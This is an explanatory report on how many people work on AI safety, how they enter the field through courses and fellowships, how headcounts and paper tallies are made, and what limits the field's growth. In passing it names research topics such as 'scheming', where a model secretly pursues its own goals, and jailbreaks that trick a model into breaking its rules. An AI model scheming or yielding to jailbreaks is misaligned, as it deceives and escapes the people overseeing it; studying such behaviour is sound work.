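# The size of the AI alignment research workforce and what limits its growth

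## Who works on AI safety and how people enter the field

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The field includes machine learning researchers, software engineers and policy analysts, along with staff who handle hiring, funding and operations. Some study misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon. Others study accidents, in which a capable system pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The field is small compared with the AI industry, and many people in it think it needs to grow much faster, but they disagree about what limits its growth. Some point to a shortage of experienced researchers who can train newcomers, others to a shortage of money or grantmakers, and others to a shortage of managers, operations staff and founders.

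### Technical and non-technical work

Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its core is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. It also includes interpretability (studying a model's internal computations to learn how it arrives at its answers), evaluations (testing whether a model can do dangerous things) and robustness (keeping a model reliable when its inputs are strange or hostile). Non-technical AI safety is policy, governance and advocacy work to prevent the same harms, such as drafting a reporting rule for AI accidents or persuading a legislature to pass it. A few jobs need both kinds of skill. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of technical measures that make a high-risk model harder to steal, which it classes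 as "technical AI governance".

Who counts as working on AI safety depends on which harms count as serious. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) say there is no consensus on what counts as AI safety research. They defend the simplest answer, that any project belongs if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. This would include work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. In practice, they argue, people in the field tend to reserve the label for work on catastrophic risks from future systems and treat the rest as marginal.

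The choice of definition makes a large difference to a headcount, because the wide definition brings in a second research community, AI ethics, with its own members. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) mapped 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. In the resulting network, roughly five of every six links joined work on the same side of the divide between safety and ethics (a homophily of 83.1 per cent). People who estimate the size of the AI safety workforce usually mean only the safety side.

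Even in the narrow sense, individual jobs can be hard to classify. OpenAI has advertised a senior post, *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training*, with a base salary of $380,000 to $500,000. The researcher will build safe behaviour into the company's main model training and ship the improvements in its products. That includes teaching a model to refuse harmful requests without making it less helpful with harmless ones. The job is plainly both safety research and product development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer, also began as a safety technique and made chatbots far more useful to customers. Delaney and colleagues conclude that no clear boundary separates safety research from research that makes models more capable.

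It is also unclear whether to count the engineer in Anthropic's *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards*, who trains models to detect harmful behaviour. Anthropic lists the job under "Trust & Safety", the name that internet companies have long used for content moderation. One person counting safety staff could reasonably include the whole team, and another could reasonably leave it out.

Many academics do work that some definitions of AI safety cover, whether or not they consider themselves part of the field. One example would be a computer scientist who studies why image classifiers fail on noisy photographs and has never used the word "alignment" in a paper. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. The review makes the field look more traditional than it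 is, because its search ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and all the online forums where alignment researchers publish.

### Who employs them

*Frontier AI companies*, which build the most capable models, have their own safety teams. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outside these companies, non-profits do most of the work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws on papers from a long list of safety organisations, including Redwood Research, FAR.AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). The list also includes a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, and university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A list of employers is a poor guide to the number of people in the field, because this one includes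 both small organisations like Palisade Research and companies like Google Research and Meta, which employ thousands of people on other things.

Start-ups make up the rest. Some sell safety tools or testing to other companies, and others do research with investors' money. Many grew out of training programmes. MATS, a large fellowship programme based in Berkeley and London, says its former participants have founded more than 30 organisations and research teams, including Apollo Research, Atla AI and Leap Labs.

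### From a first course to a job

People usually enter the field by taking an introductory course, then doing a part-time project, then a fellowship, and finally getting a job, though not everyone gets that far.

A typical first step is BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour online course taken over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call with an expert. BlueDot, a non-profit that has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, calls its courses the main entry point into the field. BlueDot has an interest in saying this, but the size of its intake makes the claim believable.

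Part-time projects let newcomers who have finished a course do research for the first time. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project* involves 25 hours of work and a weekly one-hour small-group check-in with an expert. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs each participant with a mentor, an experienced researcher who sets or guides the project, for three months of remote work at 5 to 20 hours a week. It does not require previous research experience. Its spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, with mentors from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford, MIT and many other institutions.

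The next step is a fellowship, a training programme of about three months in which the newcomer does research under a mentor, usually full-time and with a stipend. Examples include MATS, Astra, LASR, Pivotal and the Anthropic Fellows programme. A full-time fellowship takes 400 hours or more, compared with 30 for the course and 65 to 260 for a SPAR project.

Not everyone takes the steps in order. MATS admits people with no background in AI safety, and companies can hire established machine learning researchers who have never taken a BlueDot course. A fellowship alone also doesn't qualify someone for senior jobs. For the robustness post described above, OpenAI is looking for someone with at least four years of experience in AI safety.

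### A fellowship week by week

Mentors have a large say in who gets into MATS. Applicants for the cohort that starts in January 2027 first completed a general form and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced on the Empirical track, for people who run experiments on AI models, then took assessments of their research taste and coding. MATS says that mentors next read the applications to their own "streams" (research agendas with one or more mentors each), interviewed the applicants who interested them and ranked them. A matching process combined the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own. The fellowships reject most applicants, and MATS does not admit anyone whom no mentor wants, even if their test scores are high.

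MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes the ten-week cohort that ran from 28 September to 4 December, though some cohorts last twelve weeks. Fellows spend the first week choosing a project. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run, mentors pitch ideas at an opening session, and fellows try some of them out for about a week before stating their preferences. Each fellow then gets a project and a primary mentor in the second week. Other mentors set the direction before fellows arrive.

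From then on, fellows spend about 40 hours a week running experiments, writing or working on proofs, including at least an hour meeting with their mentor. Between meetings, they and their mentor exchange messages on Slack. The amount of help varies considerably. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, two or three hours a week with a mentor is not unusual. One biosecurity mentor offers half an hour on Mondays and Thursdays and warns applicants not to expect help debugging code. Most fellows also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, whose job is to notice when a project has stalled and help get it moving. There are also seminars, workshops, short talks by other fellows, hikes and film nights.

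Each MATS fellow submits a research plan around the midpoint of the programme, which ends with a symposium. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and it ended with ten spotlight talks and a poster session that covered every project.

Most fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months, in which MATS expects them to work much more independently. MATS decides who gets an extension based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work from the first phase, and it accepts more than 80 per cent of applicants. It estimated in January 2026 that about 60 per cent of all the time fellows spend in the programme falls in the extension, so the term "three-month fellowship" understates what many of them receive.

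A fellow in the winter 2027 cohort receives $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. Fellows on the technical tracks also get a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month. Each fellow also takes up a mentor's time, which these figures don't include.

### The jobs around the research

A *research manager* helps researchers with their projects and careers through planning, feedback and coaching, while the mentor sets the research direction. At MATS, the job includes regular check-ins, career advice and help with conference submissions. *Operations* staff handle an organisation's finance, hiring, legal matters, offices and events. They might also find housing in Berkeley for a cohort of fellows, so that the mentors don't have to.

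*Field-builders* enlarge or improve the field. They run fellowships, advise people on careers and connect organisations with one another. MATS opened a track called *Founding and Field-Building* in autumn 2026. One of its projects is with Halcyon, which invests in safety companies and makes grants. Halcyon wants fellows to go through the thousands of people in its contact database and work out who would suit which of the companies it backs. The track also takes prospective *founders*, who want to start new organisations, and "general managers", who can take charge of a promising idea and build a team around it.

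*Grantmakers* decide which projects a foundation or fund will pay for. Grants fund much of the field, and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, notes in its guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* that a specific person had to review and approve each grant that supports its own work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement with a large philanthropic funder, where a fellow investigates proposals and writes up the case for or against them. The fellow might also draft part of a public call for proposals, which requires a long literature review and interviews with experts, or persuade a researcher to start on a neglected problem.

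### What makes a limit binding

An organisation can be short of several things at once, but sometimes easing only one of those shortages would make it grow faster now. That shortage is its *binding limit*.

Suppose a small fellowship has one mentor, who can spare four hours a week, and each fellow needs two hours of supervision a week. The programme has stipends for two fellows and takes two. If a donor then doubles the budget, the programme can pay four fellows but still takes only two, because supervision is the limit. If a second mentor joins, it can take four. But if the second mentor had joined before the donor gave, money would have been the limit, because there would have been no stipends for a third and fourth fellow. These hours are realistic, since *Mentor*, a notice recruiting mentors for SPAR, puts the commitment at 2 to 10 hours a week.

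Money can sometimes buy what is in short supply. If a mentor would give up other work to supervise for eight hours at a price a donor would accept, then money is the limit. Much of the disagreement over what limits AI safety research concerns how much more supervision, management or judgement about grants extra money would produce, and how soon.

People in the field already make claims of this form, but they disagree about what is missing. MATS holds that "available funding and capital are outpacing the capacity for deployment" and that organisations increasingly lack management. It said this while recruiting for a course that trains such managers, which is a reason to want other evidence. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that foundations have too few people to investigate grants, and that each unfilled post usually leaves millions of dollars idle for another year.

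A commenter on that post disagreed and offered to name five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million. This objection holds only if a funder would pay those organisations without the investigation that is in short supply. The commenter's second complaint is harder to answer. Organisations announce that they desperately need people, then reject thousands of capable applicants who put in the effort to apply. A field can have many applicants and still be short of staff if those applicants cannot yet do the vacant jobs.

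## Counts of staff at AI safety organisations

The most detailed recent count of the AI safety workforce is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, posted in September 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish. He estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety, or 1,100 in total. Three years earlier, he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. All of these figures are full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time count as one.

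### How McAleese made the count

McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he could find. He used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results, and Ryan Kidd of MATS shared some data with him. He then used each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn entry and publications to estimate how many people there worked on AI safety, and added up the estimates to get his totals. He calls each estimate "an intuitive guess". For large companies like Google DeepMind, he read the published research agendas and tried to count only the teams that work on safety full-time.

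To estimate growth, he noted the year each organisation started and, if applicable, closed. He used these dates to work out which organisations existed in each year from 2010 to 2025, added up their staff, and fitted a curve to the yearly totals. For technical work, the best fit was an exponential curve, which rises by the same percentage every year.

The first version of the post listed 620 technical FTEs at 68 active organisations and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45. A reader then noticed that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared in the technical table twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese said this was a mistake. His corrected version lists Apart once, with 30 FTEs, and has totals of 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49.

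The largest technical organisation is the UK AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, followed by Anthropic with 40, METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart with 30 each. The ten largest have nearly half of all the staff. More than half of the organisations have five FTEs or fewer, and a few have only one person. A wrong guess about the size of one small group therefore hardly affects the total, but leaving out fifty of them would make it much too low.

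### How fast the technical field is growing

McAleese's fitted curves show the number of technical organisations rising by 24 per cent a year and their full-time-equivalent staff by 21 per cent, a rate that doubles the workforce in about 3.6 years. Growth between his two headcounts is faster, at about 26 per cent a year, as they rise from 300 to 600 in three years.

The curve and the headcounts differ partly because McAleese had no staff numbers for earlier years and assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety FTEs in every year from 2010. The curve therefore rises only when new organisations start, not when existing ones hire. The assumption also makes the counts for the early years too high. One reader remembered at most 30 people working on the most serious risks from AI in 2015, and McAleese agreed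 that his figure of about 50 for that year was too high.

In his 2022 post he had made a different assumption, that each organisation started with one person and grew in a straight line to its current size. The choice makes an enormous difference. Applying each assumption to the corrected 2025 table gives two very different totals for 2022, with McAleese's own estimate from that year in between:

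| How large the technical field was in 2022 | FTEs in 2022 | Yearly growth to 604 FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every organisation already had its 2025 staff | 386 | 16% |
| McAleese's estimate at the time | 300 | 26% |
| Every organisation grew in a straight line from one person | about 160 | 56% |

The middle row is the best of the three because McAleese made that estimate in 2022, when he could look at the staff pages of the time. The two extremes are unrealistic, since Anthropic surely did not have 40 safety researchers from its first day, and many organisations start with a team.

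Even so, his two headcounts cover slightly different groups of people. The 2022 list had about 20 technical organisations, while the 2025 table has 39 that existed by the end of 2022, so some of the apparent growth probably comes from better searching. But the 2022 estimate also included about 80 people under "other", mainly independent researchers, academics and participants in training programmes, and the 2025 table has no such row. Without those 80, the 2022 figure would be about 220 and the annual growth rate 40 per cent. That is probably too high, since some of the academics may now be in the table under their university groups. About 25 per cent a year is a reasonable estimate, but the data would also fit 20 or 35 per cent.

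McAleese suggests that a few thousand focused people, such as the roughly 3,000 researchers on the Human Genome Project, can make progress on a major technical problem. Starting from 604, technical AI safety would reach 3,000 in more than eight years at 21 per cent growth a year, but in less than five at 40 per cent.

McAleese's 2022 model forecast 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20 per cent below the 604 he later counted. The forecast was low because the model's curve passed through only about 230 in 2022, although McAleese had counted 300. If he had started from 300 and used the same growth rate of 28 per cent a year, he would have forecast 629.

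Another reader thought that growth had begun to level off in 2025. McAleese replied that the table could not include organisations that would start in the last months of the year. Organisations founded in 2023 have 136 FTEs in total, those founded in 2024 have 83, and those founded in 2025 have 24. This decline could reflect a real slowdown or a delay in finding new organisations, which are usually small and less likely to turn up in a web search.

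A commenter on McAleese's post estimated that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If so, growth of 21 or 26 per cent would still leave safety researchers a shrinking share of all AI researchers.

### Why the non-technical figures are weaker

By McAleese's counts, non-technical AI safety grew much faster, from 100 FTEs in 2022 to 500 in 2025, or 71 per cent a year. However, organisations that already existed by the end of 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTEs in the first version of the 2025 table, nearly three times his total for 2022. They may have hired many people, but he also seems to have counted more generously in 2025.

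McAleese cut his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute at Cambridge, to 4 after readers of the 2022 post objected that few of its researchers worked on AI safety. In 2025 he estimated 25. Someone who works there replied that its research covers many topics in AI ethics, governance and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of it concerns the risks of very advanced AI. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated.

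The same question applies to other large entries. The European AI Office, an EU body that helps enforce the bloc's AI law, has 50 FTEs in the table, the most of any non-technical organisation. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute have 15 each, and both work largely on present-day harms. Whether they belong in the count depends on the disputed boundary between AI safety and AI ethics. A stricter definition could remove well over a hundred FTEs, even if every figure in the table is correct.

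McAleese's growth rate for this group is also hard to interpret. He writes that a straight line fits the non-technical data well and represents growth of about 30 per cent a year. But in a straight-line trend the field gains the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth falls as it gets bigger. The 30 per cent can only be an average over the period.

He also found that the number of researchers listing "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, grew from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so some of the increase may come from people who were already doing similar work under another name. The increase is still good evidence that more academics want to be associated with the subject.

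### Who is missing from the count

The most important objection came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), who wrote that McAleese had counted the people who work at AI safety organisations. This count leaves out many people who work on AI safety at places that don't describe themselves that way, especially universities. It also includes staff at safety organisations who don't do safety work, but the researcher expected it to miss more people than it wrongly included.

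McAleese agreed, saying that he was using the staff of these organisations as a proxy for the whole field. He gave the example of a language model researcher who spends part of the week testing models on ordinary benchmarks and part on new alignment methods, and whom his count leaves out. The CHAI researcher replied that the count also misses some people who work on safety more or less full-time without using the label. In its guide *Loss of control*, 80,000 Hours gives the same reason for thinking that 1,100 may be an undercount.

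Readers also corrected individual entries. A CHAI researcher estimated that CHAI has about 18 technical FTEs, compared with McAleese's figure of 10, and another commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with his figure of 30. These corrections would raise the technical total by only 3 per cent. Missing groups are a bigger concern. The CHAI researcher pointed out that several Chinese groups were absent, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety, and another reader knew of dozens of unlisted organisations doing at least some safety work.

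McAleese's figure for 2016 rose from under 50 in his old post to over 100 in his new one, but the increase is weak evidence of how many people he missed, because he also changed his assumption about past staffing. Under the old assumption, the new table gives only about 34 FTEs for 2016, which is no higher than before. A commenter had taken the increase as a sign that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and suggested that the true current number might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than his count, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. The missing academics and Chinese groups are still good reasons to think the count is low.

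Training programmes also complicate the count. The technical table includes MATS with 20 FTEs, a London research hub and its related programmes with 10, and a student team at Harvard with 5. Much of the staff's work at a programme like MATS is research management and operations, which other people might not count as technical research. The fellows do research too, but 20 FTEs is too few to include both fellows and staff. Even if the 98 fellows of summer 2025 worked for only ten weeks, they would come to about 19 FTEs averaged over the year, without counting extensions or other cohorts. Fellows belong in a count of research capacity but not in a count of people with lasting jobs in the field.

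### Earlier estimates

Before McAleese's first count, most estimates were rough guesses of around 100 people. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2022 that there were about ten technical safety groups with about ten researchers each, up from roughly 30 researchers in total in 2017. Other estimates that year were between 100 and 200.

80,000 Hours used a figure of 300 for the number of people working directly on the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. In December 2022 it raised this to 400, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. Hilton (2023) explained how he had reached the new figure in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* and stressed that the increase reflected a better estimate rather than sudden growth in the field.

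Hilton combined three estimates of the technical workforce: 196 FTEs from the online database AI Watch, 580 adapted from a count by the researcher Gavin Leech, and 267 from McAleese's 2022 count with a few organisations reclassified. Hilton took their geometric mean, about 312, because it gives a very high estimate less influence than an ordinary average would. For governance and strategy, the geometric mean of three estimates (151, 100 and 81) is about 107, which brings the total to roughly 400.

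This total almost exactly matches McAleese's 2022 figure of 400, but does not independently confirm it, because his count is one of the three estimates it is based on. Leech's estimate, which included a share of academic computer science, was more than twice as many technical FTEs as either of the other two. That supports the CHAI researcher's view that academics could change the total substantially. However, Hilton's range for Leech's estimate was 125 to 1,848, so it gives little idea of how many such academics there are.

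Hilton also estimated that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, such as support staff at the same organisations, though he was very unsure and gave a range of 2 to 2,357. Adding them to his 400 gives 1,200 people in early 2023, more than McAleese counted in 2025. The difference comes from their methods, not from a decline in the field. Hilton estimated all the support staff separately, while McAleese made one guess per organisation and included support staff at some of them.

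### Estimates since McAleese's count

Counting by type of research can give a very different result. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field into research agendas and gives rough staff numbers for them. It estimates that 10 to 50 full-time equivalents work on methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. For "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by repeatedly training it on feedback about its outputs, the estimate is more than 500 "in some sense". Most of these people work on AI companies' post-training teams, which turn a raw model into a usable product.

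That one category is nearly as large as McAleese's entire technical field. He counts only 90 technical safety FTEs across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, because he tried to count the teams that work on safety full-time. Counting ordinary post-training as alignment research makes the field much larger and puts far more of it inside companies. Adding up Arb's categories would not give a reliable total, though, because the same person can appear in several.

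Arb's *Methodology* page says that the field is growing at around 20 per cent a year, close to McAleese's fitted rate, but does not show how this figure was calculated. The review grew much faster, from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Its compilers explain that "We looked harder and the field has grown", and both reasons probably apply to McAleese's lists too.

Nobody seems to have published a new count of organisations and their staff in 2026. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), published by 80,000 Hours, gives the highest recent estimate, of "a few thousand" people focused on the most important risks from advanced AI. *Loss of control*, also from 80,000 Hours, repeats the figure and adds that not all of these people work on the risk of AI systems seeking power. 80,000 Hours gives no breakdown or calculation. The estimate is plausible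 if McAleese missed many academics and company staff, but it shouldn't be read as growth from his 1,100, because it covers a wider group.

If the organisations on McAleese's technical list and new ones like them kept growing at 21 to 26 per cent a year, they would have between 770 and 810 FTEs by December 2026.

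## Counts of safety staff and safety papers at companies and universities

Staff counts are least reliable for frontier AI companies, most of which do not publish the size of their safety teams. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 40 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, for a total of 85. Six months later, a Bloomberg columnist reportedly gave a figure more than four times as high.

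### Olson's estimate

In March 2026, Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". She called the staffing count behind this a rough estimate.

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on an anonymous news site, reports that Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. It also says that her column does not define "safety" roles or disclose how she counted. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a post on another anonymous site, repeats Olson's comparison with a flight but gives no total. The figure of 373 is consistent with that comparison, since a large long-haul jet has roughly that many seats. But it is a rough estimate known only through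 one weak source, and it supports "a few hundred people" better than it supports an exact count.

Mentat attributes roughly 200 people to OpenAI and two or three to xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. McAleese's figure for those two companies is 70. Mentat's count is about 2.4 times McAleese's there and 13 times McAleese's at OpenAI, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the total difference between the counts.

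McAleese's figure of fifteen people for OpenAI is probably much too low. In a company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety, OpenAI listed eight safety research subteams and projects. They include interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations and work on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Fifteen people would average fewer than two per subteam or project. McAleese relied heavily on published research, so he would have missed people whose work isn't published.

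Growth in the six months between the counts explains very little of the difference. Even at 26 per cent a year, 85 FTEs would have become only about 95.

### How a definition can change the count fourfold

A hypothetical company has 20 researchers in alignment and interpretability, 20 people who test new models for dangerous abilities, 25 who build filters and watch for abuse, and 20 who work on policy. Both 20 and 85 are correct counts of its safety staff, depending on whether the definition covers only the first group or all four.

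In its answer to the survey, Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, safeguards, and a "frontier red team" that looks for dangerous abilities. McAleese tried to count only teams that work full-time on technical safety. He put governance staff in a separate table, with 10 FTEs each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and adding those 20 would raise his count from 85 to 105. Olson may have included policy and trust-and-safety staff throughout, which would explain much of the remaining difference between the two counts, but without her definition this is a guess.

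Safety researchers are hard to count even in a group of four. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI reported three people on a team that did both long-term research and product work, such as blocking jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its own rules). A fourth person worked only on product safety. A strict count of researchers could give any number from zero to three, depending on how the three team members divided their time. A year later, the institute found no evidence of a "meaningful safety team" at xAI.

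Headcounts from the companies themselves would settle much of this, and the institute has asked for them twice. It asks about teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, with each person counted once, under their main team. In 2025 OpenAI described its teams in general terms without a number, and the Chinese company Zhipu declined to answer, calling the matter confidential. In 2026 only Zhipu, by then renamed Z.ai, gave a number. It reported "10+" technical FTEs in a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety, most of whom McAleese's definition would leave out.

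The 3.4 per cent is even harder to interpret than the 373, because it also depends on how many other people the companies employ. Intelligibberish put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500 in March 2026, with a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI had 200 safety staff throughout, their share would fall from 4.4 to 2.5 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that sales and related roles grew in a year from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's job openings, and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. A falling safety share may be grounds for criticising a company's priorities, but it does not mean that fewer people work on safety.

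### What the companies publish

Papers are easier to count than people. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index includes a tally of company publications that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the AI Lab Watch project, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026. The tally excludes capabilities research, papers on hallucinations and the "model cards" that companies publish with new models.

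| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The institute found no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Z.ai nonetheless has ten or more people in product safety, so paper counts don't reliably indicate staff numbers.

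The three largest publishers published 22 papers in 2023 and 38 in 2025, an increase of about 31 per cent a year. That is slightly faster than McAleese's growth rates for the field. But a few more or fewer papers would change the rate considerably, and someone else took over the list partway through 2025, which may have affected the count.

OpenAI's nine papers in 2025 amount to 0.6 per person if it had 15 safety researchers, or 0.045 if it had 200. Anthropic's 20 papers amount to 0.5 per person on McAleese's figure of 40. If Mentat's figure of 200 for OpenAI is right, most of those people must be doing work other than writing papers of this kind, such as testing models before release or training them to refuse dangerous requests.

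### Safety as a share of company research

Counts that use a wider definition of safety include many more company papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted research on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025. Adjusted for each institution's share of a paper's authorship, 255 of 1,272 company papers (20 per cent) and 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14 per cent) were on "safety and reliability". The Future of Life Institute's tally includes only about 60 company papers up to the end of 2024. The companies and dates don't match exactly, but the difference is probably mainly because "safety and reliability" covers much more than extreme risks.

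In January 2026 an outside analyst tried to measure how the share of publications about safety was changing at the three leading AI companies, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The analyst used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate, from each title alone, the probabilities that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analyst then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company. Anthropic's safety share fell clearly, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly.

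The fall at Anthropic surprised the analyst, but readers soon found that it probably occurred because the analysis had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place the company publishes many of its safety results. The missing posts included work on lie detection and on how models pick up hidden traits from training data. The analyst agreed to add them in a second version.

Google DeepMind has the opposite problem because it publishes many science papers that have little to do with its Gemini models, and each one lowers its safety share. The analyst also acknowledged that a blog post on a company's front page differs from an entry in a paper index, so comparing levels between companies makes little sense.

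An even more serious objection is that AI companies are often willing to publish safety research but keep private most of their work on making frontier models more capable. If a company had one safety researcher who published everything and a thousand capabilities researchers who published nothing, safety would make up 100 per cent of its published research. The 20 per cent in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also measures what companies choose to publish, so it can't be used to work out how they divide their staff.

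### Papers and authors at conferences

Most academic researchers do publish their main work, so conference papers are better evidence for universities. The most recent count is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which argues that AI safety research neglects racism against Black people. To test this, Silva analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. The safety class covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing "highly capable systems", including against misuse and loss of control.

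By this count, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Each year, on average, the number of papers more than doubled, while the number of safety staff in McAleese's data grew by about a quarter. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the same period, but safety's share of their papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent.

The growth in safety papers does not show that the number of safety researchers also doubled every year. There were few highly capable systems to study in 2020, and someone who worked on the robustness of image classifiers then would have been classed under "reliability". If the same person now studies jailbreaks of chatbots, their papers count as safety. Some of the growth therefore comes from existing researchers who changed subject, though they are now doing safety research.

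McAleese's list also seems to leave out a lot of academic work, judging by the 2025 total of 1,282 papers. If an average paper takes six months of full-time work in total, those papers took about 640 person-years, more than the roughly 600 FTEs he estimated for the whole technical field. Many people on his list work at organisations that publish mainly outside conferences, or do evaluations and management instead of writing conference papers. The six months is an assumption, but the true figure would have to be far lower for the people on his list to have written all these papers.

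Roytburg also counted authors in a study of the divide between safety and ethics, which covers a similar set of conferences. Of the 20,690 people who wrote at least one safety or ethics paper between 2020 and 2025, 9,634 had papers that matched only safety keywords. Of these, 1,233 had two or more papers. The other 87 per cent had one, and many of them may be students or collaborators who contributed to a single project before returning to other work.

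The figure of 1,233 is a better guide to the number of committed researchers, but it leaves out some of the most productive. A paper counted as purely safety only if it matched none of the 102 ethics keywords, and a single paper that matched one moved its author into the mixed group. The more papers someone writes, the more likely they are to have such a match. Among authors with two or more papers, 2,328 were mixed, nearly twice as many as were purely safety. The mixed group certainly includes safety researchers who once wrote about fairness or transparency, as well as ethics researchers who once wrote about robustness.

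Roytburg's count also omits 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. It includes no preprints or forum posts, so it misses alignment researchers who rarely submit to conferences. But it covers six years, so it includes people who have since left the field.

### University groups and China

McAleese's first technical table listed about 130 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 16 university groups. The largest group was the Stanford Center for AI Safety with 20, followed by David Krueger's group with 15 and David Bau's interpretability group with 12.

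One of his readers suggested adding university initiatives labelled "responsible AI", such as one at Carnegie Mellon. The technical table also includes only one Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The non-technical table has a few more, including Concordia AI with 8 and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance with 5. China very likely has at least 2 per cent of the world's technical safety researchers, but the technical table implies that it has less.

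Company publications are a poor basis for estimating China's share of safety research, since the Future of Life Institute found only four papers from Chinese companies, all from Alibaba. Conference counts are more promising because Silva classifies papers by topic, so a safety paper from a university in Beijing or Shanghai counts even if its authors have never described themselves as working on AI safety. Sorting the 1,282 papers from 2025 by their authors' institutions would give a much better estimate of China's share than any list of organisations.

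### Departures and closed teams

Safety teams also lose people. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the staff who once focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) had left OpenAI. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) recommended that OpenAI "rebuild lost safety team capacity".

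The claim comes from one researcher who had left, but it is compatible with Mentat's figure of 200 safety staff in 2026, because the researcher was talking about a much narrower group and OpenAI may have hired since. OpenAI still published 9 safety papers in 2025, down from 12 in 2024. But papers often appear months after the work, so some of these may have come from people who had already left.

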